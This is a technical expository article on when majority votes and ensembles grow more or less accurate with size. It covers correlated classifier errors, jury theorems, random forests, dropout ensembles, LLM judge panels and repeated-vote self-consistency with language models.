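The published error counts are enough to calculate how often the classifiers fail together. The three classifiers make 763 errors in total. In about 212 of these, only one classifier is wrong, and the majority is wrong on about 217 speakers. If exactly two classifiers are wrong on x speakers and all three are wrong on y, then x + y = 217 and 2x + 3y = 763 − 212, so y is about 117.

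| Classifiers that are wrong | Speakers in the study (approximate) | Speakers if mistakes were independent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,332 | 1,102 |
| One | 212 | 559 |
| Two | 100 | 94 |
| Three | 117 | 5 |

Nearly all the shortfall comes from speakers whom all three classifiers misclassify. A majority vote can correct a mistake only if just one classifier makes it, and such mistakes are much rarer than they would be if the classifiers made errors independently.

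The classifiers' mistakes overlap partly because members of the public are harder to recognise than officials. The classifiers correctly label 71% to 79% of the public, compared with 91% to 94% of officials. If mistakes were independent within each group, the majority would be right on about 93.1% of all speakers, so this difference explains just over one percentage point of the gap. Wrong labels from the research assistants may explain some more of it, because when all three classifiers correctly contradict a wrong label, each is counted as making the same error.

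Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the votes are not independent, but say Condorcet's theorem would predict their result under weak positive correlation. The correlation is not weak, however, since their counts imply an average of about 0.52 between the errors of two classifiers, where 0 means no association and 1 means that they always fail together. When one classifier is wrong, another is also wrong about 59% of the time.

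### Adding copies of a voter

The council classifiers still gain a little from voting, but dependence between voters can make a larger odd panel less accurate. Three independent voters of skill 0.7 have a majority accuracy of 0.784. If two more voters join and always copy the first, the first voter's answer always gets at least three of the five votes, so accuracy falls to 0.7.

The first copy causes half of the loss. The panel then has four votes, and if a coin toss settles ties, its accuracy is the average accuracy of the four three-vote panels formed by dropping one vote. Dropping either of the identical votes leaves the original panel, with accuracy 0.784. Dropping either of the others leaves two identical votes that always outvote the third, so the accuracy is 0.7. The average is 0.742.

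Copying a voter gives that voter's vote more weight, so it can help if the voter is much stronger than the others, like the juror of skill 0.9 with two colleagues of skill 0.6. Copying every voter once doesn't change the majority's decision.

### A shared answer

Voters can also depend on a common source without copying one another. Suppose an answer that everyone can see, such as a newspaper's forecast, is right with probability 0.7, and so is each voter's own judgment. Each voter adopts the shared answer half the time. The effect on the panel depends on whether the voters adopt it on the same questions.

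| Voters, n | Independent votes | All adopt the shared answer on the same half of questions | Each voter adopts it at random half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0.700 |
| 3 | 0.784 | 0.742 | 0.742 |
| 5 | 0.837 | 0.768 | 0.752 |
| 7 | 0.874 | 0.787 | 0.751 |
| 9 | 0.901 | 0.801 | 0.748 |
| Limit | 1.000 | 0.850 | 0.700 |

If all voters adopt the shared answer together, the panel's accuracy is 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × P(n), where P(n) is the accuracy of n independent voters. It rises with each added pair of voters but can't exceed 0.85, because on half the questions all voters give the same answer, which is right with probability 0.7 regardless of the panel's size.

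If each voter decides separately whether to adopt the shared answer, each is right with probability 0.85 when that answer is right and 0.35 when it is wrong. A very large panel is therefore right only when the shared answer is, even though about half its members use their own judgment. Small panels do better because, when the shared answer is wrong, enough members sometimes reach the right answer independently to form a majority. This happens on 23.5% of such questions with five voters and 17.2% with nine.

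*Decision accuracy in complex environments is often maximized by small group sizes* (Kao and Couzin, 2014) uses this model to study animals choosing between two options, such as two feeding places. Each animal follows either a cue that all of them perceive alike or one it perceives independently. Accuracy is sure to keep rising towards 1 as the group grows only if the probability of using the independent cue, multiplied by that cue's reliability, exceeds one half. In the example the product is 0.35. When the product is below one half, accuracy peaks at a finite, often small, group size, and a very large group is only as reliable as the shared cue.

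Dietrich and Spiekermann's *Jury Theorems* gives an equivalent threshold for an opinion leader whom each of the other voters follows with a fixed probability. With skill p, large panels become infallible only if that probability is below 1 − 1/(2p). At skill 0.7 the threshold is 0.286, so large panels do not become infallible if voters follow the leader 30% of the time.

Kao and Couzin find that accuracy rises steadily with group size in only a minority of environments. They counted combinations of model settings rather than surveying real habitats, so their result shows that small groups can be the most accurate but not how often this happens in nature. *Modular structure within groups causes information loss but can improve decision accuracy* reports that dividing a large group into modules makes it act like a smaller one. This discards information, which normally lowers accuracy but can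 raise it when a shared cue would otherwise dominate the decision.

### Ladha's results on correlated votes

In 1992 the political scientist Krishna Ladha showed that a majority can approach certainty without independence if the votes are only weakly correlated on average. Arrhenius and Markström restate the theorem as a lower bound:

P(n) ≥ d² / (σ² + d²)

Here d is the expected number of correct votes minus n/2, and σ² is the variance of the number of correct votes, a measure of how widely it ranges around its average. If every voter has skill p and every pair of votes has correlation ρ, then

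σ² = n · p(1 − p) · (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Positive correlation raises the variance and lowers the bound. As n grows, the bound tends to 1 if ρ is zero, but for positive ρ it tends to

(p − ½)² / ((p − ½)² + ρ · p(1 − p))

The bound can be far too cautious because it uses only correlations between pairs. When the whole panel adopts the shared answer on the same questions, ρ is 0.5 and the bound for very large panels is 0.28, while their true accuracy is 0.85. When each voter adopts it separately, ρ is 0.25 and the bound rises to 0.43, but true accuracy falls to 0.70. A lower correlation between pairs therefore does not guarantee a more accurate majority in a large panel, since that accuracy depends on how often more than half of the members are wrong together.

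Negative correlation can make a majority much more accurate. Suppose exactly two of three voters are always right, with each pair equally likely. Each voter has skill 2/3, but the majority never errs because only one voter is wrong each time. In the same arrangement for larger panels, Ladha's bound is exactly 1, since the number of correct votes never varies and σ² is zero. Arrhenius and Markström describe this arrangement but write that the bound tends to 0.

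Ladha's second theorem, from 1993, covers interchangeable voters, meaning that any group of them is as likely to all be right as any other group of the same size. It gives several conditions under which a majority is more accurate than a single voter. *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2012) notes that the theorem needs a small correction, because a majority cannot be more accurate than voters who are always right. It also proves a more general version, in which accuracy keeps rising as the panel grows from one odd size to the next.

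### Why independence and competence conflict

That version is part of a wider argument about Condorcet's conditions. Dietrich and Spiekermann imagine a government in late 2007 that asks its economic advisers whether a recession is coming. The advisers don't talk to each other, but they read the same data and rely on the same theories. If the data are misleading, most advisers will be wrong. Dietrich and List make a similar point about courts in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*. Jurors' votes are independent only if nothing that comes after the facts of the case affects all of them, but jurors learn about those facts only through shared evidence.

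Independence is plausible if we consider only questions with the same evidence, theories and other common influences, because the advisers' remaining differences, such as how carefully each one reads the data, may be unrelated. But when the shared data are misleading, each adviser is more likely to be wrong than right. Averaged over all questions, the advisers are right more than half the time, but their errors are correlated. Condorcet's theorem requires both independence and accuracy above one half, and Dietrich and Spiekermann argue that in practice the two almost never hold together.

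They illustrate the danger with advisers who are right with probability 0.99 on easy problems and 0.49 on difficult ones, where the two kinds are equally common. A single adviser is right with probability 0.74. A majority vote of three is right with probability 0.742, but a vote of 101 is right with probability of only about 0.71. The 101 advisers solve almost all the easy problems but only about 42% of the difficult ones. As the panel grows, that share falls towards zero, so overall accuracy falls towards 0.5.

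Their own theorem still assumes that voters are independent on each specific problem, but it weakens the condition on skill. All voters must have the same skill on any given problem, and a skill of ½ + ε must be at least as common across problems as a skill of ½ − ε, for every ε > 0. Accuracy then never falls as odd-sized panels grow, and it approaches the share of problems on which skill is above one half, plus half the share on which it is exactly one half.

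This follows from the gain formula in Condorcet's theorem. Adding two voters changes accuracy by a multiple of (p(1 − p))^(m+1) · (2p − 1). At skills of ½ + ε and ½ − ε, the first factor is the same and the second has opposite signs, so the gain on one kind of problem equals the loss on the other. If problems with skill ½ + ε are at least as common as problems with skill ½ − ε, the total change cannot be negative. The economists don't meet this condition because their skill is often 0.49 but never 0.51.

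The copying examples support Dietrich and Spiekermann's view that infallibility is an artifact of unjustified premises, but they also show that larger groups are not always more reliable.

- When the whole panel adopts a shared answer on half the questions, every voter's skill is 1 on 35% of questions, 0 on 15% and 0.7 on the other 50%. This meets the condition, and accuracy rises towards 0.85 as the theorem predicts.
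- When each voter adopts the shared answer separately, skill is 0.85 on 70% of questions and 0.35 on 30%. It is never 0.65, so the condition fails, and accuracy falls beyond five voters.
- When two newcomers copy the first voter, fixing that voter's answer gives the copies a skill of 1 or 0 while the other two voters still have 0.7. Skills are unequal, so the theorem does not apply. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also warns that holding common causes fixed cannot make votes independent when one vote directly influences another.

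The claim that larger groups are more reliable is therefore defensible when new voters resemble the existing ones and depend on them no more than the existing voters depend on one another. It does not justify adding copies of existing voters. Repeated calls to one model fit the theorem better if each call is a fresh attempt, but the mix of easy and hard questions still matters.

### Mistakes that different models share

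Models from different companies also make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. The rate is higher for models that are more accurate, and for those that share a developer or a base architecture. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* cites a rate of 60% from this work for some benchmarks.

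The nine judges came from seven model families. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, their majority was right on 72.0% of items, compared with 71.8% for the best judge and about 94% for a simulated panel with independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their votes were independent. The simulation allowed for items on which people disagreed more, but this accounted for only 6.8% of the gap.

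The number of effective votes in the paper's title comes from the formula

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. It is the number of independent votes whose average would vary as much as the panel's. With nine judges and ρ = 0.391, the result is 2.18. More judges with the same correlation could never raise it above 1/ρ, or about 2.6. By the same formula, the three council classifiers provide about 1.5 effective votes.

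The formula measures redundancy but does not predict accuracy. In the shared-answer examples, a very large panel has two effective votes if its members adopt the answer together and four if they adopt it separately, yet it is more accurate when they adopt it together.

Errors overlap even more in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) finds correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini models on 568 questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. The human range comes from earlier research, so the comparison is loose. An unexpected outcome also pushes every sensible forecaster's error in the same direction, so some correlation is unavoidable.

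*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best model. Weak voters can also make a majority less accurate than its best voter, so that difference alone does not prove that the models share errors. But 15 independent voters who are each right 70% of the time would reach 95%, and the models fell far short of that because they agreed on wrong options.

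The benchmark paper also notes that on 98.4% of questions at least one model was right, and concludes that the group collectively "knows" the answer. This is weak evidence of knowledge, because at least one of fifteen random guessers choosing among four options would be right 98.7% of the time.

Mixing model families may reduce correlation without making shared errors much rarer. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) compared 15 models from five families on true and false claims. They read the models' judgments with probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity. With one type of probe, the correlation between errors was 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them, but the share of false claims that both models in a pair accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the correlation also fell, but the share rose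 from 8.4% to 8.9%.

If two models accept false claims at rates e₁ and e₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, both accept the same false claim with probability

e₁e₂ + ρ · √(e₁(1 − e₁) · e₂(1 − e₂))

If two classifiers each have an error rate of 20%, lowering the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the probability that both are wrong from 9.8% to 8.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but lowering both error rates to 15% reduces that probability to 6.8%. A pair of more accurate models from one family can therefore share fewer errors than a less accurate pair from different families.

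## Neural networks and random forests scored on whole test sets

Suppose the members of an ensemble are random variations on one trained model. Because they differ only randomly, they are independent on any single question, but their chance of being right varies from question to question. A score over a whole test set combines the results from all these questions. Mattei and Garreau show that the effect of adding members on this score depends on how it penalises mistakes.

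In their main experiment, Mattei and Garreau trained a small neural network to distinguish melanoma, a skin cancer, from benign keratosis, a harmless growth that looks much like it. They used 1,548 images for training, 221 for validation and 443 for testing. The network used dropout, which randomly switches off each unit in certain layers with probability one half. They left dropout on during testing, so each pass through the network used a different random subset of units and gave a slightly different probability of melanoma. They averaged the probabilities over increasing numbers of passes and repeated the procedure 500 times to reduce the effect of chance.

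Accuracy over the whole test set showed no steady trend as the ensemble grew. The pattern became clear when they separated the images that an infinitely large ensemble would classify correctly from those it would get wrong. Accuracy rose with ensemble size in the first group and fell in the second. Overall accuracy is a weighted average of the two, so it can move either way. (The paper's introduction swaps the two directions, but its plots and theory agree on this order.)

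Cross-entropy fell as copies were added, over the whole test set and in both groups, including the images on which accuracy also fell. This penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the ensemble gives to the correct class, so it is 0.105 for a probability of 0.9 and 2.303 for 0.1.

### Why convex penalties fall

Cross-entropy is a convex penalty, so the penalty on an average of several predictions is never more than the average of their penalties. For example, if two copies assign probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 to the correct class, their average penalty is 1.204, while the penalty on their averaged prediction, 0.5, is 0.693.

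Mattei and Garreau's central result, Theorem 2, combines convexity with a simple fact about averages. If we leave out each of n predictions in turn and average the rest, the n resulting averages have the same mean as the original n predictions. For example, leaving out each of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 in turn gives averages of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, and both sets have a mean of 0.7.

Because the penalty is convex, the penalty on the full average is at most the mean penalty on the averages that leave out one member. Removing a random member therefore never lowers the penalty on average, whatever the members are like. If any n − 1 members are also statistically the same as any other n − 1, each smaller average has the expected penalty of an ensemble of n − 1, so the expected penalty for n members is no higher than for n − 1.

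This is the argument about dismissing a random member of an even panel, applied to a different score. Majority accuracy jumps from 0 to 1 when the correct answer gets more than half the votes, so it is not convex and the proof does not apply to it.

### The same votes under two scores

Independent voters of skill 0.7 show the difference. Suppose a panel reports the share of its votes that went to the correct answer, and the penalty is the squared distance between that share and 1. The share averages 0.7, which is 0.3 short of 1 and contributes 0.3² = 0.09. It also varies by chance, with variance 0.7 × 0.3/n. The expected squared error is therefore

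0.09 + 0.21/n

For voters of skill 0.3, it is 0.49 + 0.21/n. The table compares these values with accuracy under strict majority.

| Voters, n | Squared error at skill 0.7 | Accuracy at skill 0.7 | Squared error at skill 0.3 | Accuracy at skill 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.300 | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0.300 |
| 2 | 0.195 | 0.490 | 0.595 | 0.090 |
| 3 | 0.160 | 0.784 | 0.560 | 0.216 |
| 4 | 0.143 | 0.652 | 0.543 | 0.084 |
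| 5 | 0.132 | 0.837 | 0.532 | 0.163 |
| 6 | 0.125 | 0.744 | 0.525 | 0.070 |

The nth voter lowers the squared error by 0.21/(n(n − 1)), whether n is odd or even. The error falls even at skill 0.3, where larger panels are less often right. A single voter of skill 0.3 is wrong 70% of the time and incurs the full penalty of 1 each time. A large panel is almost always wrong, but less confidently, since it reports a share close to 0.3 and incurs a penalty of about 0.49.

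Cross-entropy can fall for the same reason on images that the ensemble increasingly misclassifies, so a falling cross-entropy is no evidence that the ensemble classifies more images correctly. In the lecture slides *Ensembles in machine learning* (Mattei, 2026), dropout ensembles and ensembles of separately trained networks do extremely well on measures such as cross-entropy but are "a bit less impressive" on accuracy.

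Without the condition on order, adding a voter can increase the squared error. If two independent voters each have skill 0.7, adding a third who always copies the first raises the squared error from 0.195 to 0.207, because the first voter's vote then counts twice. The theorem also doesn't cover boosting, which trains each new model to correct the errors of earlier ones.

### Theorem 9 and its limits

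For accuracy, Mattei and Garreau prove a weaker result, Theorem 9, which covers one question at a time and assumes that members are drawn independently and in the same way. Beyond some ensemble size, every added member raises the probability of a correct answer if an infinitely large ensemble would answer correctly, and lowers it if that ensemble would answer incorrectly. With two classes, the theorem needs the same conditions as their result on thresholds. Plain yes-or-no votes don't meet these conditions because only ensembles with an even number of members can tie.

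Averaging probabilities largely avoids this problem. If one copy of a network gives melanoma a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.4, their votes tie 1–1, but their average is 0.65 and the ensemble predicts melanoma. A tie would need an average of exactly 0.5, which hardly ever happens when the probabilities can take very many values. Even-sized ensembles therefore don't tie systematically more often than odd-sized ones.

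Accuracy can still fall at first. Suppose a copy gives the correct class a probability close to 0.6 on 80% of draws and close to 0.25 on the other 20%. The average is 0.53, so a very large ensemble is right. But one low value outweighs one or two high ones, so accuracy falls from 0.80 with one copy to 0.64 with two and 0.51 with three. Three high values outweigh one low one, so accuracy recovers to 0.82 with four copies.

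The theorem doesn't give the size at which steady improvement or decline begins. Another of Mattei and Garreau's experiments, which involves a related theorem about smooth penalties, shows that a change of direction can come late. About 450 people guessed the audience scores that 20 upcoming films would receive, and Mattei and Garreau averaged the guesses of random groups of up to 50. Squared error, which is convex, fell as the groups grew for all six films they plotted. They also tried two penalties that level off for large errors and stop being convex when the error exceeds 10 points. In theory, these penalties should eventually fall as groups grow if the whole crowd's average guess is within 10 points of the truth, and rise if it is further away. For a Smurfs film, the crowd's average was off by about 13.8 points, and both penalties fell at first and rose only later.

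With more than two classes, the conditions are much stricter. The scores must vary continuously, and their spread must be fairly similar in all directions. Mattei and Garreau call this quite restrictive. The part of the theorem about decline also requires the correct class to have the lowest average score. If the correct diagnosis has the second-highest average score out of seven, a large ensemble gets it wrong, but the theorem does not cover this case.

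*Selecting a number of voters for a voting ensemble* (2021) gives a result that isn't limited to large numbers of voters. It starts with a fixed set of classifiers and draws an odd number of voters from it at random. Adding two voters makes the majority vote more accurate on examples that fewer than half of the set get wrong and less accurate on the others, until the minority is too small to win a vote. If 51 of 101 classifiers are wrong about an example, one chosen at random is wrong 50.5% of the time, but a vote of all 101 is always wrong.

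### Random forests on 306 datasets

A random forest is an ensemble of decision trees, each built from a different random sample of the training data. It usually classifies by majority vote, so convexity does not rule out a rise in its error rate as trees are added. In *To Tune or Not to Tune the Number of Trees*, Probst and Boulesteix (2018) asked whether users should search for the best number of trees or grow as many as their computing resources allow.

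They used 306 datasets from OpenML, a public database. Of these, 149 had two classes, 44 had more than two and 113 required a numerical prediction. For each dataset, they grew 1,000 forests of 2,000 trees each and averaged the results at each forest size. They scored each observation using only the trees that had not been trained on it, about 37% of the forest. Their software broke ties at random, which removes the usual penalty for an even number of votes.

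On most datasets the error rate fell quickly and then levelled off, but on 16 of the 149 two-class datasets it rose again, ending at least half a percentage point above its lowest value between 10 and 250 trees. The median of these 16 rises was 1.2 percentage points, and the largest was 11.7. The error rate also rose by at least half a point on 5 of the 44 datasets with more than two classes. The rises came from observations that a single tree misclassifies slightly more than half the time.

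Cross-entropy and the Brier score, which is the squared error of the vote share, fell steadily on all the two-class datasets. Probst and Boulesteix derive the expected Brier score for an observation that a single tree gets wrong with probability ε:

ε² + ε(1 − ε)/T

T is the number of trees. With ε = 0.3, this is the formula for voters of skill 0.7.

For numerical predictions, the mean squared error fell steadily, as the theory requires, but the median squared error often didn't. On about half of these datasets, some forest of 250 or fewer trees had a lower median squared error than the forest of 2,000. Probst and Boulesteix suggest that extra trees may reduce the errors on a few extreme observations while making the typical error larger.

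They recommend setting the number of trees as high as computing time allows, rather than tuning it. On two-class datasets, going from 10 trees to 250 lowered the error rate by an average of 3.1 percentage points, while going from 250 to 2,000 lowered it by only 0.2.

One of their reasons is that scores based on probabilities don't get worse with more trees. This won't persuade someone who uses only the forest's decisions and counts its errors. A better reason is that the rise may not recur on new data. Of the 16 two-class datasets with a rise, 15 were in the smaller half of the collection, where a few observations can change the shape of the curve. A user who stopped at the minimum might be fitting the number of trees to those observations. Extra trees also give more precise estimates of which features matter.

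### How many members are enough

*Hyperparameters and Tuning Strategies for Random Forest* (2018) repeats the advice to use plenty of trees, but attributes the largest gain to the first 100 trees instead of the first 250. The two figures are compatible because, when only 37% of the trees score each observation, a forest of 250 has about 92 votes per observation.

*How Many Trees in a Random Forest?* (Porvatov, Dukhovny and Lange, 2026) proposes an automatic way to find a sufficient number of trees. The program compares forests of three sizes, such as 100, 200 and 400 trees, and tries larger or smaller sizes until another doubling changes the score by less than a chosen tolerance, such as 0.1%. It usually selects fewer trees than the common rule of thumb on standard datasets, but more on some biological datasets with very many features. The program finds where the score levels off, which may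 not be where the error rate is lowest.

Porvatov and colleagues also describe an earlier estimate by Hernández-Lobato and colleagues of how many trees a forest needs to agree with an infinitely large one on a fraction α of cases:

T ≈ (0.399 · f(½)/(1 − α))²

Here f(½) measures how often the trees split almost evenly on an observation. If every split from 0 to 100% is equally common, f(½) is 1, and the forest needs about 64 trees for 95% agreement with the infinite forest and about 1,600 for 99%. Cutting disagreement to a fifth takes 25 times as many trees. The infinite forest can be wrong, so agreement with it is not the same as accuracy.

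Small experiments may be unable to identify the best ensemble size. *OxEnsemble* (2025) tested ensembles of 3 to 21 networks on two collections of skin images, using a score that combines ranking accuracy with fairness. The score showed no consistent trend with size, and the best size on validation data did not reliably predict the best size on test data. The paper settles on 21 members, citing jury theorems. That is a reasonable default, but those theorems concern majority decisions, and Probst and Boulesteix show that ranking accuracy can fall as an ensemble grows.

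In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025), ensembles answered only when all their members agreed. Larger ensembles answered fewer cases, but their answers were more stable. The answers were generally more accurate too, though the improvement varied widely from case to case.

*Ensemble Performance Through the Lens of Linear Independence of Classifier Votes* (2025) describes the trade-off between ensemble size and performance as an open theoretical question. Theorem 2 answers this question for convex penalties when the members are interchangeable and have equal weight, but someone deciding whether to add a particular model usually knows that it differs from the others.

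*Screen Before You Add* (2026) considers this choice for squared error when the ensemble uses the best possible weights. A new model that is worse than the existing ensemble can still improve it if their errors partly cancel. Suppose the true probability of an event is 0.6, the ensemble predicts 0.4 and the new model predicts 0.9. The new model is further from the truth, but giving it a weight of 0.4 produces the correct probability, 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.6. A new model that predicted 0.3 would be equally far from the truth, but it should get no weight because its error is in the same direction as the ensemble's and larger.

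## A language model answering easy and hard questions by repeated vote

A language model picks its words partly at random, so it may answer the same question differently each time. Many people therefore ask it several times and take the most common answer, a method called self-consistency. Google used a vote of 32 answers per question to get a record score for its Gemini Ultra model on a widely used set of exam questions. *Are More LM Calls All You Need?* (Chen, Davis and colleagues, 2024) found that accuracy can rise at first and then fall as the number of calls to the model grows.

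The researchers tested GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model since replaced by much stronger ones, on four sets of multiple-choice questions. The sets contained 151 questions in high-school physics, 817 that test truthfulness, 198 in graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) and 500 claims to check. For each question, they collected 400 answers. To simulate a panel of a given size, they drew that many answers at random from the 400, allowing repeats, and averaged the results over 1,000 runs.

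As the panels grew, accuracy on the physics questions rose and then fell, and accuracy on the claims did the same between 2 and 1,000 votes. The votes on any one question are independent because they are drawn at random, so the fall can't come from calls that influence one another. Chen and colleagues explain it by the mix of questions. The correct answer was the model's most likely one on 53% of the physics questions, and accuracy on these rose with every increase in votes. A wrong answer was more likely on the other 47%, and accuracy on these fell. A very large panel would therefore be right on about 53% of the physics questions. Dietrich and Spiekermann's economic advisers, who face both easy and difficult problems, are a human example of the same mixture.

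Chen and colleagues also had the model check its own answers and counted only those it marked as correct. With this change, accuracy on the physics questions fell and then rose as the number of answers increased, the reverse of the pattern under plain voting. Checking did not reliably improve accuracy. On the truthfulness questions, the best result with plain voting was higher than the best with checked answers.

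### A set with two kinds of question

Suppose every question has two possible answers. The model has skill 0.9 on 60% of the questions and 0.4 on the other 40%. The table uses only odd numbers of votes, so ties cannot occur.

| Votes per question | Accuracy on easy questions | Accuracy on hard questions | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.400 | 0.700 |
| 3 | 0.972 | 0.352 | 0.724 |
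| 5 | 0.991 | 0.317 | 0.722 |
| 7 | 0.997 | 0.290 | 0.714 |
| 9 | 0.999 | 0.267 | 0.706 |
| 11 | 1.000 | 0.247 | 0.698 |
| 101 | 1.000 | 0.021 | 0.608 |
| Limit | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.600 |

Going from one vote to three adds 0.6 × 0.072 = 0.043 to overall accuracy on the easy questions and subtracts 0.4 × 0.048 = 0.019 on the hard ones. Going from three to five adds 0.012 and subtracts 0.014. With three votes, the model already gets 97% of the easy questions right, so more votes can add little there, but its accuracy on the hard questions is still about a third and can fall toward zero. With eleven votes, the model is less accurate overall than with a single vote.

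The opposite can happen when the model's skill on the easy questions is closer to one half than its skill on the hard ones. If the model has skill 0.6 on half the questions and 0.1 on the rest, its accuracy is 0.350 with one vote, 0.338 with three, 0.346 with five and 0.356 with seven, and it rises towards 0.500 as more votes are added. After three votes, accuracy on the hard questions is already close to zero and can fall little further, while accuracy on the easy ones keeps improving. Someone who stopped testing at three votes would wrongly conclude that voting makes this model worse.

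### When accuracy changes direction

Let α be the share of easy questions, p₁ the skill on them and p₂ the skill on hard ones. By the gain formula from Condorcet's theorem, two more votes raise the accuracy of a panel of 2m+1 when

α(2p₁ − 1) · (p₁(1 − p₁))^(m+1) > (1 − α)(1 − 2p₂) · (p₂(1 − p₂))^(m+1)

The left side measures the gain on easy questions and the right side the loss on hard ones. Each time the panel grows by two, the left side is multiplied by p₁(1 − p₁) and the right side by p₂(1 − p₂). These products are largest, at 0.25, when skill is one half. In the table's example they are 0.09 for the easy questions and 0.24 for the hard ones, so the gain shrinks much faster than the loss. The later changes in accuracy therefore come mostly from the questions on which skill is nearer to one half.

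With two kinds of question, the curve can therefore turn at most once.

- If the easy questions are farther from one half than the hard ones (p₁ + p₂ > 1), accuracy rises and then falls when the first two extra votes help. When they don't, it never rises.
- If the hard questions are farther from one half (p₁ + p₂ < 1), accuracy falls and then rises when the first two extra votes hurt. When they don't, it never falls.
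- If both kinds are equally far from one half, accuracy keeps rising when most questions are easy, keeps falling when most are hard, and stays the same when the numbers are equal.

The first two extra votes help when the share of easy questions is greater than

p₂(1 − p₂)(1 − 2p₂) / [p₂(1 − p₂)(1 − 2p₂) + p₁(1 − p₁)(2p₁ − 1)]

When the model's skill is 0.9 on easy questions and 0.4 on hard ones, this threshold is 0.4. The share of easy questions is 0.6, which is above the threshold, so accuracy rises at first. With skills of 0.6 and 0.1, the threshold is 0.6 and the share is 0.5, which is below the threshold, so accuracy falls at first.

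Chen and colleagues use the same threshold in their Theorem 2 but match it with the wrong curves. According to the theorem, accuracy would only rise in the set with skills of 0.9 and 0.4, and only fall in the set with skills of 0.6 and 0.1. The version published at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference has the same conditions as the preprint. The mistake comes from a step in the proof where they assume that p₁(1 − p₁) is larger than p₂(1 − p₂) when p₁ + p₂ exceeds 1. It is smaller. For skills of 0.9 and 0.4, the two products are 0.09 and 0.24. The proof also contradicts the theorem on which sets make accuracy rise first and which make it fall first.

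The mistake doesn't affect their experiments, and their simulations fit the corrected conditions. With skills of 0.85 and 0.4, where the threshold is about 0.35, accuracy rose and then fell. With skills of 0.85 and 0.1, where the threshold is about 0.45, accuracy kept rising when 60% of the questions were easy, but fell and then rose when 40% were.

### The best number of votes

When accuracy rises and then falls, its peak is near the point where the gain on easy questions equals the loss on hard ones. Setting the two sides of the inequality equal and solving for the number of votes gives

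n* = 2 · ln[α(2p₁ − 1) / ((1 − α)(1 − 2p₂))] / ln[p₂(1 − p₂) / (p₁(1 − p₁))]

Adding two votes helps as long as the panel has fewer than n* − 1 votes, so the best odd panel size is the one closest to n*. In the example, n* = 2 · ln 6 / ln 2.667, or about 3.65. Since n* − 1 is about 2.65, the panel should grow from one vote to three and stop there.

Chen and colleagues give the same formula but round the result up, to four in this case. If a coin toss settles ties, four votes are as accurate as three, so rounding up only adds an unnecessary call. Their condition for using the formula repeats the mistake in Theorem 2. It requires the share of easy questions to be below the threshold, when it must be above it.

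The best number of votes, n*, depends strongly on skill. If 60% of the questions are easy and the hard ones have skill 0.4, n* is about 5 when skill on the easy questions is 0.85, and about 30 when it is 0.65. In the second case, skill on the easy and hard questions is almost equally far from one half, so it takes many more votes before adding another loses more accuracy on the hard questions than it gains on the easy ones. Missing n* slightly usually has little effect on accuracy, because the curve is flat near its peak. In the example with a peak at three votes, using five instead lowers accuracy by only 0.002.

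To test the formula, Chen and colleagues simulated 15 sets of questions with two levels of skill and estimated the skills from 100 questions in each. The predicted number of votes matched the best number in every simulation. Real questions have many levels of skill, so for the four real sets they fitted a separate curve to each question. On a hard question, they let accuracy with n votes fall as

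exp(−c₁n − c₂√n + c₃)

and on an easy question they let the error fall in the same way. They chose the constants from results with between 2 and 100 calls, and the fitted curves then predicted accuracy at other panel sizes closely. This requires many calls and a set of questions with known answers. Liu (2026), in *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference*, reduces the number of calls to two per question.

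### Questions that cancel out

If a model has a 0.7 chance of voting correctly on one two-answer question and a 0.3 chance on another, the majority's average accuracy across the two is one half for any odd number of votes. Adding votes raises accuracy on the first question by as much as it lowers accuracy on the second, as in Dietrich and Spiekermann's theorem.

In *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?*, Liu (2026) uses this symmetry to give a complete classification of vote-accuracy curves. Liu pairs each question of skill q with one of skill 1 − q until no more pairs are possible, and sets aside the questions with skill exactly one half. At each distance from one half, the questions left over are either all easy or all hard. Liu proves that this imbalance determines accuracy at every odd panel size. Conversely, the imbalance can be worked out exactly from the whole curve.

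In symbols, let r = q(1 − q) for a skill q above one half, and let

w(r) = (share of questions with skill q − share with skill 1 − q) · (2q − 1)

Then accuracy with a single vote is

P(1) = ½ + ½ · Σ w(r)

and two more votes change it by

P(2m+3) − P(2m+1) = C(2m+1, m+1) · Σ w(r) · r^(m+1)

where both sums run over all values of r. For the set with skills of 0.9 and 0.4, w is 0.48 at r = 0.09 and −0.08 at r = 0.24. These add up to 0.40, which gives the starting accuracy of 0.70. If w is never negative, Dietrich and Spiekermann's condition holds and accuracy never falls.

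Very different sets of questions can have the same curve. Suppose one model has skill 0.9 on 40% of the questions and guesses on the other 60%, while another has skill 0.9 on 70% and 0.1 on the other 30%. After cancellation, both have an imbalance of 40% at skill 0.9, so their accuracy is the same at every odd number of votes, rising from 0.66 with one vote toward 0.70. Their votes on individual questions would differ, however. The first model would split its votes about evenly on 60% of the questions, while the second would vote almost unanimously for the wrong answer on 30%.

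Single-vote accuracy is an even poorer guide to the effect of voting. Liu gives five sets of questions on which a single vote is right 75% of the time. The shares in the table are rounded.

| Questions in the set | Accuracy with 5 votes | Accuracy in the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 75% always right, 25% always wrong | 0.750 | 0.750 |
| 67% always right, 33% at skill 0.25 | 0.701 | 0.667 |
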